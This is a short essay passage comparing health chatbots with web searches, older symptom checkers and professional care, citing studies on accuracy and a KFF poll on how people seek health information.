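Critics of health chatbots compare them with a good doctor, but supporters can fairly object that the real alternative is often a web search or no care at all. Search results are fragmented and often put severe but unlikely diseases first, which can feed anxiety, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Older online symptom checkers were right only 20% to 40% of the time in studies cited by Breda and colleagues. A current model that asks good questions could well do better than both.

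Bean's group compared chatbots with people's usual sources, and the chatbots of 2024 did no better. The result might be different today, or among people who can't afford a doctor, for whom a chatbot only has to improve on their own judgement. But 80% of American adults had sought health information from a professional in the year before KFF's March poll. Many chatbot users could probably have asked a professional, and for them, being wrongly told to wait may be worse than getting no advice.
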